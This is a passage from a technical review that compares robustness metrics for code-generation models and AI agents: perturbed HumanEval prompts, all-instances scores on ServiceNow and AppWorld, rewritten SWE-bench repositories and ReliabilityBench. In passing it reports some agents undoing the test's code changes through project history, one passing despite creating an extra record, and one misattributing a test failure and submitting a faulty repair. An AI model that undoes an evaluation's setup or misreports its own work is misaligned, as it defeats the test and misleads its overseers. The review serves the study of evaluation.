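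The category scores have the same label as ReCode's but are not comparable with them. For Magicoder in Java, they equal the average of the scores for the separate types of change, whereas ReCode requires success on all the types together. Magicoder's syntax score is 57%, but it solved all five dead-code variants on only 4% of tasks, so its score under ReCode's rule could be at most 4%. Qwen2.5-Coder solved all five on 3%. Dead code was thus at least as damaging to these newer models as to CodeGen, and it was also by far the worst syntax change in C++ and JavaScript.

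The all-variants scores may also include run-to-run randomness, because the study keeps identical copies of a variant and its account of decoding is contradictory. The study notes that sampling gives varied outputs for identical prompts.

The results suggest that the models did sample, so that five copies of a variant were five attempts that all had to succeed. Putting a description into the past tense always gives the same text, so Wang and colleagues ran it once per task. The new study ran it five times. These are the robust drops for the four models that appear in both:

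| Model | Python, one greedy run (%) | Java, five runs (%) | C++, five runs (%) | JavaScript, five runs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InCoder-1B | −6 | 100 | 54 | 42 |
| InCoder-6B | 12 | 67 | 50 | 47 |
| CodeGen-2B-multi | −4 | 43 | 45 | 39 |
| CodeGen-6B-multi | 3 | 72 | 48 | 57 |

The programming language and the stricter tests could account for some of the difference, and the InCoder-1B figure for Java is based on only a few tasks. But each drop is relative to the originals in the same language with the same tests. It's hard to see why changing the tense of an English sentence would hardly matter in Python but halve the successes everywhere else. Repeated sampling would easily explain this. The study has no results for five runs on the unchanged originals, so there is no way to subtract the effect of repeated sampling.

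That also weakens its conclusions about languages. It describes Java as the most resilient of the three and C++ as the most fragile, but elsewhere it states that the stronger models had their largest drops in Java. The figures don't support a single ranking of the languages, because Magicoder's largest drop was in JavaScript for changes to docstrings and function names, in Java for changes to syntax, and in C++ for changes to format.

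The stricter tests lowered the scores but left the robust drops much the same. For Magicoder's docstring variants in Java, the drop was 33% with the strict tests and 30% with the original ones. For the two newer models, however, scores on the original tasks differ between the two sets of tests by exactly two percentage points in all twelve cases, which real differences between programs would be unlikely to produce. The older models' scores show no such pattern.

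Finally, the study tested a possible remedy, in which Magicoder corrected the spelling and grammar of each altered docstring before writing the program. In JavaScript, this fixed an average of 11.7% of cases and broke 4.6%. The gains were smaller in Java (7.4% fixed, 5.8% broken) and C++ (6.4% fixed, 4.3% broken). Correction helped with typos and stray spaces but not with back-translation or synonyms, which often left no mistake to correct. Some of the fixes and breakages would probably have occurred on a second run even without correction.

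### Translating C into Rust

A failed variant can matter less in an automatic translation system, because the system checks its own output. *Feedback Loops and Code Perturbations in LLM-based Software Engineering* used 50 C files, 30 of them private code from the car industry. A model translated each file into Rust. The system then compiled the translation and compared its behaviour with the original's on many automatically generated inputs. If a check failed, the model received the error and tried again, up to a total of five attempts.

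With GPT-4o mini and unchanged code, the chance that at least one of five complete runs succeeded was 69% without feedback and 79% with it. The study then tried 51 changes to the C code, from renaming variables to rearranging conditions. Most had little effect. The exception, in which a language model moved blocks of code into separate functions, may have made the program's flow harder to follow.

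To see how the changes add up, the study drew 10,000 random sets of 20 versions and took the lowest, average and highest pass@5 for every file. The average was practically the same as for unchanged code, but the gap between the lowest and the highest was wide. The study shows this gap in a chart but gives no number for the lowest score, which is its version of robust pass.

The unchanged average and wide gap are what one would expect if results mostly varied at random, since the lowest of twenty noisy estimates will be low and the highest will be high. The same is true of the study's reported gain from keeping the best version, which was up to nine percentage points over unchanged code. Twenty versions also give the system many more attempts, so to show that variety itself helps, the study would have needed a comparison with the same number of attempts on the unchanged files.

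### Best cases and averages

In *Benchmarking and Revisiting Code Generation Assessment*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) took the opposite approach to ReCode's and looked for the best wording of each task. They made 12,834 variants of HumanEval's 164 prompts using ten kinds of change, including typos, synonyms, paraphrases by GPT-4o and extra examples. Five open models with 6.7 to 8 billion parameters each wrote ten programs per variant at a temperature of 0.8.

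The strongest of these models, DeepSeek, solved an average of 68.0% of the original tasks in one attempt. Its average was 60.1% across the paraphrased descriptions and 78.0% when only the best paraphrase of each task counted. The team argues that comparing models on their best wording is fairer, since a benchmark's single prompt may suit some models more than others. This is reasonable for a programmer who can rephrase a request until the program works, but it doesn't help someone who needs the first wording to work. The study doesn't report a score for the worst wording or for solving all variants of a task.

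Luck also raises the best-wording score, because the highest of several estimates tends to be too high. It affects the study's main measure of sensitivity too. This measure, mutation bias, is the average absolute difference between a model's success rate on an original and on its variants. Mutation bias is never zero, which the team takes as evidence that the variants affect correctness. But if a model solves a task half the time, its success rates on two batches of ten runs of the same prompt will differ by about 18 percentage points on average. DeepSeek's mutation bias over all ten kinds of change was 12.8 points. Without a comparison between two batches of the same prompt, we can't tell how much of that comes from the wording.

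Like ReCode's robust relative, the measure favours poor models. InCoder, which solved under 8% of the originals, had a mutation bias of only 2.8. At least one entry in the results must be wrong, because the average size of the changes can't be smaller than the average change. When GPT-4o rewrote the descriptions to fit the examples better, CodeLlama's average success rate reportedly rose by almost 20 points, but its mutation bias for the same variants was 11.

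### Comparing ways to train a model

*Proxy Compression for Language Modeling* uses robust pass to compare training methods. Most language models read text as tokens, and a typo can split a familiar word into unfamiliar pieces. Models that read individual bytes avoid this, but they train more slowly because their input is several times longer. In the study, models train mostly on compressed text, with about a tenth of the examples as plain bytes, and then work with bytes alone.

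With 14 billion parameters, the resulting models solved 29.9% or 30.5% of a stricter version of HumanEval, depending on the type of compression. A model trained only on tokens solved 29.3%, and one trained only on bytes solved 24.4%. According to the study, the new models also kept most of the robustness of byte-level models. Robust pass suits this comparison well because all the models were tested on the same variants and trained in the same study with similar amounts of computation.

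Training on altered prompts would be a more direct way to improve the score. Wang and colleagues suggested using ReCode's own variants as extra training data but left this for later work. A model trained on certain variant types might improve on those but not on others, so a fair test would have to include types absent from its training.

### Few results for current models

None of these studies reports robust pass for a leading model of 2026. The newest commercial model with scores for altered prompts is GPT-4o mini, from 2024. The C-to-Rust study ran the more recent GPT-5 mini, but only on unchanged code. *A Multi-Language Perspective* tested no commercial models and acknowledges that larger models may handle superficial changes better. Whether dead code would still mislead a current model is an open question that would take little effort to answer.

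ReCode may no longer be the best way to answer this question. HumanEval has been public since 2021 and ReCode's variants since 2022, so current models may have seen both during training. A model that recognises a task from memory could solve every variant regardless of wording. Private tasks avoid this problem, which is one reason the C-to-Rust study included company code. Its system did 12% better on the public files than on the private files. The private files were slightly shorter but had more branches, so memory isn't the only possible explanation.

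## Agent benchmarks that require success on every instance

Agent benchmarks often group tasks that share an operation but differ in names, dates or records, and seldom test several wordings of one request. *AppWorld-UL* (2026), which describes a benchmark of agents that consult their users, gives the template "Buy me {color} shirt in {size} size on Amazon". Each way of filling in the blanks produces an instance of the same task type.

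Two instances of this type are not equivalent variants, because they have different correct outcomes. An agent that buys a blue shirt for someone who wanted a red one has failed. *Same Tasks, Different Apps* (2026) uses a stricter rule, under which two tasks are the same only if they share the goal, parameters, starting state and success condition. Its benchmark changes only the phone app in which the agent does the task, whereas instances change the parameters and often the starting state.

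Changes between instances can make a task harder. In *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026) describe phone tasks in which the user may have three contacts or fifty. They automatically check that the wallet balance covers each transfer, because an agent cannot send $200 from a wallet that holds $100. An agent that fails one instance out of ten may have failed because that instance was harder. An all-instances score, the share of task types on which the agent completes every instance, therefore reflects both robustness and differences in difficulty.

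Varying the instances prevents one kind of false success. D'Oro and colleagues recorded the clicks and keystrokes of a model's successful runs, then used a small script to replay them without reading the screen. On OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks that always start from the same state, the script succeeded on 71.1% of tasks, compared with 70.6% for the model. On their own benchmark, DigiWorld, which varies the details of the task, the data and the look of the apps, the script scored 6.9% and the model 45.7%. Repeating one fixed task would not expose such a script, because the same clicks would work nearly every time.

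### Ten instances of 33 office tasks

*Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed results on how often agents solve every instance of a task. The agents were tested on ServiceNow, a platform that companies use to manage IT requests and equipment. The 33 task types include ordering an iPad, reporting an incident, filtering a list of users and reading a value off a chart. Each type has ten instances, which differ in their records, filters and field values.

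The experiment compares three agent designs. The tool-use agent picks from 83 ready-made operations. The web agent works in a browser, and the terminal agent writes commands that call the platform's programming interface directly. Each design ran with four models from early 2026, which are no longer the newest.

Bechard and colleagues use the pass^k formula, $\binom{c}{k}/\binom{10}{k}$, for *k* instances drawn without replacement from the ten instances of a task type, where *c* is the number of those ten that the agent completed. They then average the result over task types. They keep the name pass^k, although they vary the instance, whereas τ-bench repeats the same task. In the table, the average is the success rate on single instances.

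| Model | Agent | Average (%) | All of 3 (%) | All of 5 (%) | All 10 (%) | At least 1 of 10 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Terminal | 73.3 | 43.9 | 27.6 | 9.1 | 97.0 |
| | Web | 72.7 | 44.5 | 30.9 | 15.6 | 100.0 |
| | Tool-use | 11.8 | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 42.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Terminal | 78.7 | 59.6 | 50.3 | 40.6 | 96.9 |
| | Web | 77.9 | 60.9 | 53.6 | 48.4 | 100.0 |
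| | Tool-use | 16.1 | 3.4 | 1.8 | 0.0 | 54.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | Terminal | 77.0 | 65.5 | 57.6 | 45.5 | 84.8 |
| | Web | 69.4 | 46.4 | 33.5 | 15.2 | 87.9 |
| | Tool-use | 18.5 | 8.4 | 3.9 | 0.0 | 33.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Terminal | 78.5 | 57.9 | 46.8 | 33.3 | 97.0 |
| | Web | 62.1 | 31.4 | 20.5 | 12.1 | 100.0 |
| | Tool-use | 14.2 | 3.2 | 1.6 | 0.0 | 42.4 |

The terminal agent with Opus succeeded 78.7% of the time but completed all ten instances of only 40.6% of task types. That is still far more than the 9% or so expected if it had an independent 78.7% chance of success on every instance. The terminal agents with other models also exceeded the rates given by this calculation: 9.1% against 4% for Sonnet, 45.5% against 7% for GPT-5.4, and 33.3% against 9% for Gemini.

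Sonnet's score is closest to the equal-chance prediction because its failures were spread over nearly all the task types. The table's percentages can be turned back into numbers of types (a few rows seem to leave out one or two types, so the totals vary slightly):

| Terminal agent with | Types with all 10 completed | Types with 1 to 9 | Types with none | Success rate on types with 1 to 9 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
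| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3 | 29 | 1 | 73 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13 | 18 | 1 | 68 |
| GPT-5.4 | 15 | 13 | 5 | 80 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11 | 21 | 1 | 71 |

GPT-5.4's average score was less than four points higher than Sonnet's, but it completed five times as many task types. It also completed more types than Opus, despite a slightly lower average. About two thirds of GPT-5.4's failures were on five types that it never solved. A company could avoid using GPT-5.4 for those five types and get a much higher success rate on the rest, which wouldn't work with Sonnet.

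Success varied widely with the kind of operation. Across the four models, terminal agents completed all ten instances of 69.4% of the task types that involve ordering from a catalogue and 55.0% of those that involve filling in a form to create a record. These account for 36 of the 42 complete sets in the table above. Bechard and colleagues report a score of zero for every category in which the agent has to read or compute a displayed value, such as a number on a chart. No terminal agent managed to act as another user, which depends on cookies stored in the browser, but web agents did so 95% of the time.

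### Comparing the three designs

Over the full benchmark of 729 tasks on three platforms, the terminal and web agents had nearly the same average success rate with three of the four models. With GPT-5.4, for example, they scored 73.5% and 73.4%. On ServiceNow alone, GPT-5.4's terminal agent led its web agent by about eight points on average success rate and by 30 points when all ten instances had to succeed. Gemini's terminal agent also led on both measures.

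With the two Claude models, the designs were within a point of each other on the ServiceNow average, and the web agent did better on all ten. But that lead amounts to two task types for each model. D'Oro and colleagues recommend Wilson intervals for small samples like these, because the usual formula gives an interval of zero width when every run succeeds or every run fails. If the task types are treated as a random sample, these are the 95% Wilson intervals for the share with all ten completed:

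| Model | Terminal (%) | Web (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3–24 | 7–32 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 26–58 | 32–65 |
| GPT-5.4 | 30–62 | 7–31 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20–50 | 5–27 |

Only the GPT-5.4 difference is clearly too large to be easily explained by which task types were sampled. Bechard and colleagues also do not claim that either design is generally more consistent.

The tool-use agent's zeros are mostly due to its tools. For 21 of the 33 task types, the catalogue of operations had no suitable tool, and some of the tools in it couldn't set every field a task required. When Bechard and colleagues replaced the catalogue with one general tool for calling the programming interface, the average with Sonnet rose from 11.5% to 72.6%. They don't report an all-ten score for that version.

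### AppWorld's scenario score

AppWorld, which Trivedi and colleagues released in 2024, simulates nine everyday apps, including shopping, email and payments. The agent operates them by writing Python code. Unit tests check that it made the required changes and no others, and that any answer it gave was right. *HyperAgent* (2026) describes each scenario as a task type with three instances, which AppWorld calls variants. The normal test set has 56 scenarios (168 tasks). The challenge set has 139 scenarios (417 tasks), and its tasks are longer and sometimes involve unfamiliar apps.

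AppWorld has two main scores. Task goal completion is the share of tasks the agent completes, and scenario goal completion is the share of scenarios in which it completes all three tasks. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Language Model Agents* (Gupta, Singh et al., 2025) reports both scores for GPT-4o, with and without worked examples of similar tasks, and reprints results for an agent that other researchers trained with LOOP, a reinforcement-learning method. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) gives both scores for DeepSeek-V3.1.

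The strongest agent here is Qwen3-14B, a small model that Pu, Li and colleagues trained by trial and error in the simulated apps (*Explore More, Drift Less*, 2026). It topped the public leaderboard in February 2026. The scenario scores come from *Not All Skills Help* (2026), which lists them for the leaderboard's best entry, a trained Qwen3-14B that is apparently the same agent.

The last column shows how often three successes would coincide if every task had the same chance and the results were independent:

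| Agent | Test set | Tasks (%) | Scenarios (%) | Equal-chance prediction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no examples | normal | 35.1 | 15.2 | 4.3 |
| GPT-4o, two selected examples | normal | 65.8 | 53.6 | 28.5 |
| | challenge | 38.7 | 24.8 | 5.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B trained with LOOP | normal | 71.3 | 53.6 | 36.2 |
| | challenge | 45.7 | 26.6 | 9.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, plain agent | normal | 63.7 | 42.9 | 25.8 |
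| | challenge | 41.5 | 21.6 | 7.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, with examples | normal | 64.3 | 46.4 | 26.6 |
| | challenge | 46.0 | 27.3 | 9.7 |
| Qwen3-14B, leaderboard entry | normal | 86.9 | 80.4 | 65.6 |
| | challenge | 67.6 | 50.4 | 30.9 |

Every scenario score is well above the prediction, so successes cluster within scenarios. On the normal set, the Qwen3-14B agent completed 45 scenarios but only 11 of the 33 tasks in the other 11 scenarios. Some operations are evidently much easier for an agent than others, regardless of the details.

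The two scores can still rank agents differently. The LOOP agent completed 5.5 percentage points more of the normal tasks than GPT-4o with examples, but the same number of scenarios. With examples added to its prompt, DeepSeek completed only one more task on the normal set but two more scenarios.

An agent's scenario score can rise without the agent becoming more consistent, because the score also rises when the agent gets better at every task. If its chance of success on every task goes from 80% to 90%, the share of scenarios it completes goes from 51% to 73%, although its results are no more clustered than before. Researchers often treat a gain in the scenario score as a gain in consistency. *Toolcompass* (2026), for example, reports an improvement of 5.28 points over LOOP on unfamiliar tasks and concludes that its gains are consistent across the instances of a scenario.

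Gupta and colleagues have somewhat better evidence. Using two well-chosen examples instead of one fixed example raised GPT-4o's task score by 15.2 points and its scenario score by 23.2. Under the equal-chance calculation, the scenario score would have risen by only 15.5 points, so a disproportionate share of the extra successes came in scenarios that the agent then completed.

*Not All Skills Help* uses SGC, the abbreviation for the scenario scores above, to mean "Sub-Goal Completion", which it describes as giving partial credit. Many of its figures still correspond to whole numbers of scenarios, but the figures for GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 don't, so those aren't safe to compare with the scores above.

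### Hard instances and bad luck

Suppose an agent completes nine of ten laptop orders. The tenth may have been harder, perhaps because it asked for an unusual combination of options. The agent may have failed because of an irrelevant detail, such as an apostrophe in the employee's name. Or it may have been unlucky and would succeed on a second try. One run per instance isn't enough to distinguish these explanations.

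Gupta and colleagues' repeated runs indicate roughly how much bad luck could matter. Besides the two AppWorld scores, they report the share of tasks that GPT-4o completed in multiple runs. They don't give the number of runs, but several of their averages correspond to half a task or half a scenario, which suggests two. If there were two, the chance of three successes in a row on the same task must lie between $R^2/M$ and *R*, where *M* is the task score and *R* is the share completed twice.

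| GPT-4o on the normal set | Completed once (%) | Completed twice (%) | Three runs of the same task (%) | Three instances (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 35.1 | 22.0 | 14–22 | 15.2 |
| Two selected examples | 65.8 | 61.3 | 57–61 | 53.6 |

Without examples, GPT-4o did about as well on three different instances as expected on three runs of the same instance, so run-to-run randomness could account for the whole fall from 35.1% to 15.2%. With examples, the scenario score was 3.5 to 7.7 points below the score expected for repeated runs. That gap is only two to four scenarios, too few to show that the instances differed in difficulty.

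Bechard and colleagues repeated the whole ServiceNow test three times with Gemini. Each design's average success rate had a standard deviation of only 0.5 to 1.4 percentage points between runs. If every instance were equally hard, the standard deviation should have been about 1.9 to 2.7 points, depending on the design. Gemini may therefore have nearly always completed some instances and nearly always failed others, though three runs are too few to be sure. The three results for each instance would be more direct evidence, but the paper reports only the spread of the averages.

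In DigiWorld, about 68% of sampled configurations had a success rate of 0% and 32% had a rate of 100%. A configuration is one instance with particular data, colours and starting screen. D'Oro and colleagues describe 20 runs on each configuration, and if each had that many, luck would play almost no part in this split. But their count of 7,740 runs per model works out at 20 for each of 387 scenarios. If they drew several configurations per scenario, many would have had a single run, which can only give a rate of 0% or 100%.

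They also measured how much Claude Opus 4.6's success rate changed when they altered one thing at a time:

| What changed | Average change in success rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Details of the task, such as the amount to send | 18.6 |
| Data in the app | 17.1 |
| Colours, fonts and layout | 16.1 |
| Starting screen | 14.4 |

Changing the colours and fonts doesn't alter the task, but it affected the success rate almost as much as changing the task's details did. Either the agent was very sensitive to appearance, or much of the variation in all four rows was due to chance. Repeating identical configurations and measuring how much the success rate varies between batches would show which.

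If an instance keeps failing when rerun, the evaluator can test whether an irrelevant detail, such as an apostrophe, is the cause by changing that detail and keeping the correct outcome the same.

Cost is the usual reason for running each instance once. Bechard and colleagues estimate that ten repetitions of their full experiment would cost about $86,500, most of it for the web agents. But Gemini's terminal agent costs about $0.10 per ServiceNow task, so ten runs on all 330 instances would cost about $330.

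### A customer with a recurring job

Bechard and colleagues argue for the all-instances score from a customer's point of view, since somebody still has to supervise an automation that works four times in five. A score of 40.6% means that the agent completed all ten varied instances of about two in five kinds of job. This score is a better guide to how much work might run unattended than the average is, but it doesn't show which jobs those are.

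A company that wants to automate laptop orders needs the agent's success rate on laptop orders. Even if the agent succeeds on ten out of ten, its true success rate could plausibly be 74%, and about 52 of the next 200 orders would then fail. The four models' combined success rate of 96.1% on other catalogue orders makes such a low rate less likely. The company would learn more by testing the agent on a few dozen of its own past orders, including difficult ones, because the benchmark's instances may be easier or harder than the orders it handles.

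If staff check every order anyway, the average is more useful, because it shows how many orders they will have to redo. The share of task types with at least one success is much less useful. Bechard and colleagues take the tool-use agent's 33% to 55% on this measure as a sign that many jobs are within reach on a good attempt. But the ten attempts were at ten different instances, so one success may only mean that one instance was easier, and it doesn't complete the other nine.

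A complete set of passes can also hide mistakes. ServiceNow's tests in this experiment check that the requested record exists, but not whether the agent changed anything else. One terminal agent created two problem reports when the task asked for one, and still passed. AppWorld's tests would count an unrequested change like that as a failure.

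## Agent experiments that average over variants

The benchmarks in the last section change the correct outcome from one instance to the next. Three other agent studies keep the outcome fixed and change only the wording of the task or the style of the surrounding code, which is closer to what ReCode does. They report their main results as averages, even where the stated metric is stricter.

### Coding agents in rewritten repositories

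In August 2026, Mahmud and colleagues tested whether agents can still repair a project after its code has changed in style but not in behaviour. They used 28 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 26 from SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark of longer repairs. They tested two agent programs on these tasks. Mini-SWE agent gives the model only a command line, while OpenCode has more than a dozen tools and can hand work to sub-agents. Each program ran with four models (Qwen 3.6-27B, MiniMax M2.5, Kimi K2.5 and Claude Opus 4.5).

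Each pair attempted each task 20 times on the original code and once on each of 20 variants, for a total of 17,280 runs. Mahmud and colleagues believe this is the first systematic test of its kind, but others were asking similar questions. Gorzynski, Lee-Jones and colleagues (2026) had built families of equivalent hacking challenges in which the code changes but the way to break in stays the same. Drăgoi's master's thesis from July 2026, *Are AI Agents for Code Robust to Metamorphic Transformations?*, also studied coding agents.

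The variants come from a short program in VDL, a language that Mahmud and colleagues designed for this purpose. The program makes random choices as it rewrites parts of a repository (a project's full set of files), so each run gives a different variant. The program's text determines how likely each variant is, and therefore defines the distribution that the average is taken over.

The program in the experiment picks three of 14 transformations at random. For each one, it draws a number *p* between 0 and 1. It always selects the files that a correct repair is known to change, and it selects each other source file with probability *p*. In every selected file, it rewrites 70% of the places where the transformation applies. A typical variant targeted about 7% of the project's source lines.

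| Kind | Transformations |
|---|---|
| Rewriting existing code | swap the branches of an if statement; split a compound condition; swap the sides of a comparison; add a double negation; unroll one round of a while loop; spell out a for loop step by step; reorder a sum or product; rename local variables; split a piece of text in two |
| Adding code that has no effect | wrap a block in a condition that is always true; wrap a block in a redundant error handler; insert a block that never runs; store text that nothing reads; add a method whose body never runs |

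The last two additions are decoys. They contain words from the problem description, so an agent that searches the project for those words also finds useless code. Mahmud and colleagues limited the number of files with decoys because agents otherwise often noticed the changes and restored the original code. Some agents still did so. MiniMax, for example, found the changes in one project's history and undid them all before making its repair. Such a run effectively repeats the test on the original code, so the measured effect is probably a little too small.

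Rewriting the code lowered the success rate in 13 of the 16 combinations of agent program, model and benchmark. In six of them, the 95% confidence interval excluded zero. The largest drop was 6.7 percentage points, for Opus with mini-SWE agent on SWE-bench Pro. These are the averages over the four models:

| Benchmark | Agent program | Success on originals (%) | Drop on variants (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
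| SWE-bench Verified | mini-SWE agent | 89.1 | 1.3 |
| | OpenCode | 81.2 | 1.7 |
| SWE-bench Pro | mini-SWE agent | 76.4 | 1.9 |
| | OpenCode | 79.3 | 3.7 |

Across all runs, the drop is about 2.1 points, with a standard error of at most 0.6 points. The effect is small but almost certainly real for these 54 tasks. Tasks on which Opus had never succeeded were not eligible, because a success rate of zero cannot drop.

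Conclusions about particular agents are less certain. Mahmud and colleagues describe a "jagged robustness frontier", meaning that the most robust model in one setting can be the most fragile in another. On SWE-bench Verified, Qwen lost 0.2 points with mini-SWE agent, the smallest drop of the four models, but 5.2 points with OpenCode, the largest. Some of this change in ranking is probably noise. The drop for one model with one agent program can have a standard error of two points or more, so the ranking would change between tests even if all four models truly lost about two points. The finding that the simpler agent program is more robust depends on gaps of 0.4 and 1.8 points, which could also be due to chance.

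Rankings by success rate hardly changed after the code was rewritten. In three of the four pairings of program and benchmark, the models stayed in the same order. In the fourth, two models that had been 0.2 points apart swapped places. Someone rerunning an ordinary leaderboard on the rewritten code would probably not notice any difference.

### Where the largest drop came from

Three tasks account for about two thirds of Opus's 6.7-point drop. On the other 23, the average drop was about 2.5 points. Two of the three are repairs to Open Library, an online library catalogue. The third is a repair to Element Web, a chat program written mostly in TypeScript. The transformations apply only to Python, so Opus probably didn't have to read much rewritten code for that repair, and its drop there may be due to chance.

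With 20 runs on the original and 20 on variants, only differences of about 25 points or more can be distinguished from noise on a single task. Of the 432 combinations of task, program and model, 14 had a difference significant at the 5% level, but chance alone could produce up to about 22. Some of the 14 differences were improvements, the largest being 55 points for MiniMax with OpenCode on a repair to the plotting library Seaborn. A list of tasks that rewriting makes harder would therefore be unreliable.

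The records of individual runs show how rewriting can cause a failure. In one Open Library run, Opus searched for a word from the problem description and was misled by several decoys. In another run, Kimi's repair of the testing tool Pytest failed a unit test on a line where a transformation had split a piece of text. Kimi attributed the failure to the split, concluded that its own change was fine, and submitted a faulty repair. But Mahmud and colleagues chose most of the 20 runs they examined because something looked unusual or a language model had flagged a likely effect, so the examples can't be used to estimate how common such failures are.

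It's also unclear which transformations lowered performance, because each variant mixes three of them. Dead code was by far the most harmful syntax change for the older models tested with ReCode. Mahmud and colleagues wrote VDL programs that would apply one transformation at a time, or only changes that a programmer might plausibly make, but they haven't run them.

Rewriting had a more widespread effect on cost. On SWE-bench Verified, successful runs cost more on the variants for all eight pairs of program and model, by up to 23%. An agent may therefore pass every variant but cost more to run on them, and neither an average success rate nor an all-variants score would reflect the increase.

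### Why one run per variant suits an average

Mahmud and colleagues average over randomly drawn variants so that they can estimate the effect with a known margin of error. The average drop is also a lower bound on how much rewriting can reduce the agent's performance, since deliberately choosing the most harmful variants would reduce it at least as much.

For a fixed number of runs, using a new variant for each run gives the most precise average, because only adding variants reduces the uncertainty from having sampled just some of them. The estimate is still unbiased with one run per variant, since the expected result of a run on a randomly drawn variant is the average success rate over all variants.

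The price is that the results can't separate differences between variants ($\sigma^2$) from run-to-run randomness ($\nu$). If $\mu$ is the agent's average success rate on a task's variants, Mahmud and colleagues show that

$$\sigma^2 + \nu = \mu(1-\mu).$$

With one run on each of *N* variants, the variance of the estimated average is $\mu(1-\mu)/N$, regardless of how much of it comes from $\sigma^2$ and how much from $\nu$. If an agent passes 16 of 20 variants, the estimate is 80% with a standard error of about nine points, whether the four failures happened by chance or would happen on every run of those variants.

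### What an all-variants score would add

An evaluator could score the same runs more strictly by counting a task as solved only if the agent passes all 20 variants. Mahmud and colleagues don't report this score, but their other results put an upper limit on it. On SWE-bench Verified, 63 of the 224 combinations of task, program and model had a lower success rate on the variants than on the original, so at least one variant run must have failed in each of those 63. The all-variants score, averaged over the eight pairs of program and model, therefore can't be above 161/224, or 72%.

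The same reasoning limits how often all 20 runs on the original can have succeeded, because at least one of them must have failed in every combination where the agent did better on the variants.

| | SWE-bench Verified (%) | SWE-bench Pro (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Average on originals | 85.1 | 77.8 |
| Average over variants | 83.7 | 75.1 |
| All 20 original runs succeed | at most 84 | at most 79 |
| All 20 variant runs succeed | at most 72 | at most 62 |

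The all-variants score is therefore at least 12 points below the average over variants on both benchmarks. The table doesn't show how much of that gap comes from the rewriting, since the true figures for the originals could also be far below their limits. Anyone with the result of every run could settle this by counting how many tasks each agent solved in all 20 original runs and how many it solved in all 20 variant runs.

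This comparison needs the original tasks because most failures on the variants were unrelated to the rewriting. The published averages imply about 1,590 failures in 8,640 runs on the originals and 1,770 in 8,640 runs on the variants, so roughly nine out of ten variant failures would have been expected without the rewriting.

A failure on one variant is therefore very weak evidence against that variant. If 39 of the 40 runs on a task succeed and rewriting makes no difference, there is an even chance that the one failure is on a variant. An all-variants score would still count the task as unsolved. If five runs fail, the probability that all five are on variants by chance alone is only about 2%. Even if that happened, the evaluator would know only that the variants as a group are harder, not which ones are responsible.

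The stricter score can also make a small effect look large without making it easier to detect. If an agent has a 95% chance of solving each of 28 original tasks and a 93% chance of solving any variant of them, its expected average falls by two points, while the expected share of tasks with 20 successes out of 20 falls from 36% to 23%. But with 28 tasks, the standard error of that second difference is about 12 points, almost as large as the difference. Comparing averages would detect this change slightly more reliably.

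An all-variants score would be more informative on tasks where the agents rarely failed on the original code. A failure on a variant would then be unusual, and several failures on one task would be worth investigating. Few tasks may meet this condition for the agents in this study, but more should as agents improve.

### Two successes at each level of rewording

*ReliabilityBench*, from January 2026, measures an agent's success as a function $R(k, \varepsilon, \lambda)$, which it calls a reliability surface. Here $k$ is the number of runs that must all succeed, $\varepsilon$ is how heavily the evaluator rewords the instruction, and $\lambda$ is how often the agent's tools break down. For each combination of $\varepsilon$ and $\lambda$, the surface gives pass^k averaged over tasks.

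The experiment uses 20 office and customer-service tasks, such as scheduling a meeting or booking the cheapest flight. At $\varepsilon$ = 0.1, the instruction is varied with synonyms, different date formats or reordered details. At $\varepsilon$ = 0.2, it may also have paraphrased sentences, irrelevant information and corrections partway through. Success depends on the final state, so a flight booking must end with the right flight confirmed for the right passenger. Half the runs also include tool failures, and *k* is at most 2.

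Requiring *k* successes at one level of rewording is different from requiring success on every variant. For example, an agent that gets the same result each time it sees the same instruction might fail one of two tasks only under light rewording and the other only under heavier rewording. The surface would show 100% for the originals and 50% at each level of rewording, whatever the value of *k*. The all-variants score would be zero, because the agent fails one version of each task. If both failures were on the same task, the surface would be identical but the all-variants score would be 50%.

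In the paper's main result, Gemini 2.0 Flash's success rate fell from 96.9% on the original instructions to 88.1% at $\varepsilon$ = 0.2. The paper reports these figures as pass@1 in one place and pass^2 in another. They must be ordinary averages, because they correspond to 155 and 141 successes out of the 160 runs at each level. A pass^2 score would count 80 pairs of runs, and 96.9% of 80 is not a whole number.

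The true pass^2 depends on how the failures were distributed across pairs. The 19 failures at $\varepsilon$ = 0.2 could have affected anywhere from 10 to 19 pairs, so pass^2 there was between 76% and 88%. On the original instructions, it was between 94% and 96%. The drop in pass^2 may therefore have been from about 6 to 20 percentage points.

Twenty tasks are too few to show how widespread the problem is. Each task accounts for eight of the 160 runs at each level of rewording, because each of two agent designs attempted it twice with tool failures and twice without. The heavier rewording caused only 14 more failures than the original instructions, so the whole drop in success could be due to two tasks becoming impossible. If two of the 20 tasks were affected and the 20 were a random sample, the share of all tasks affected could plausibly be anything from 3% to 30%.

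The evidence for comparisons between agents is even weaker. *ReliabilityBench* concludes that ReAct, a simple design that alternates between reasoning and using tools, withstands stress better than Reflexion, which also has the model reflect on its failures. With Gemini at $\varepsilon$ = 0.2, ReAct succeeded in 72 of 80 runs and Reflexion in 69, a difference that one difficult task could easily account for.

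### The Princeton ratio

Rabanser and colleagues, at Princeton, tested 15 models released between March 2024 and May 2026 on 165 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that requires web browsing and work with files, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. GPT-4o wrote five paraphrases of each task in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and missing words. One version of a question about the population of Paris reads "population of capital of the country w/ eiffel tower? (most recent census)". On τ-bench, the researchers told the simulated customer to keep to the new style for the whole conversation.

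The score for prompt robustness is

$$R_{\text{prompt}} = \min\left(\frac{\text{average accuracy on the paraphrases}}{\text{average accuracy on the originals}},\; 1\right).$$

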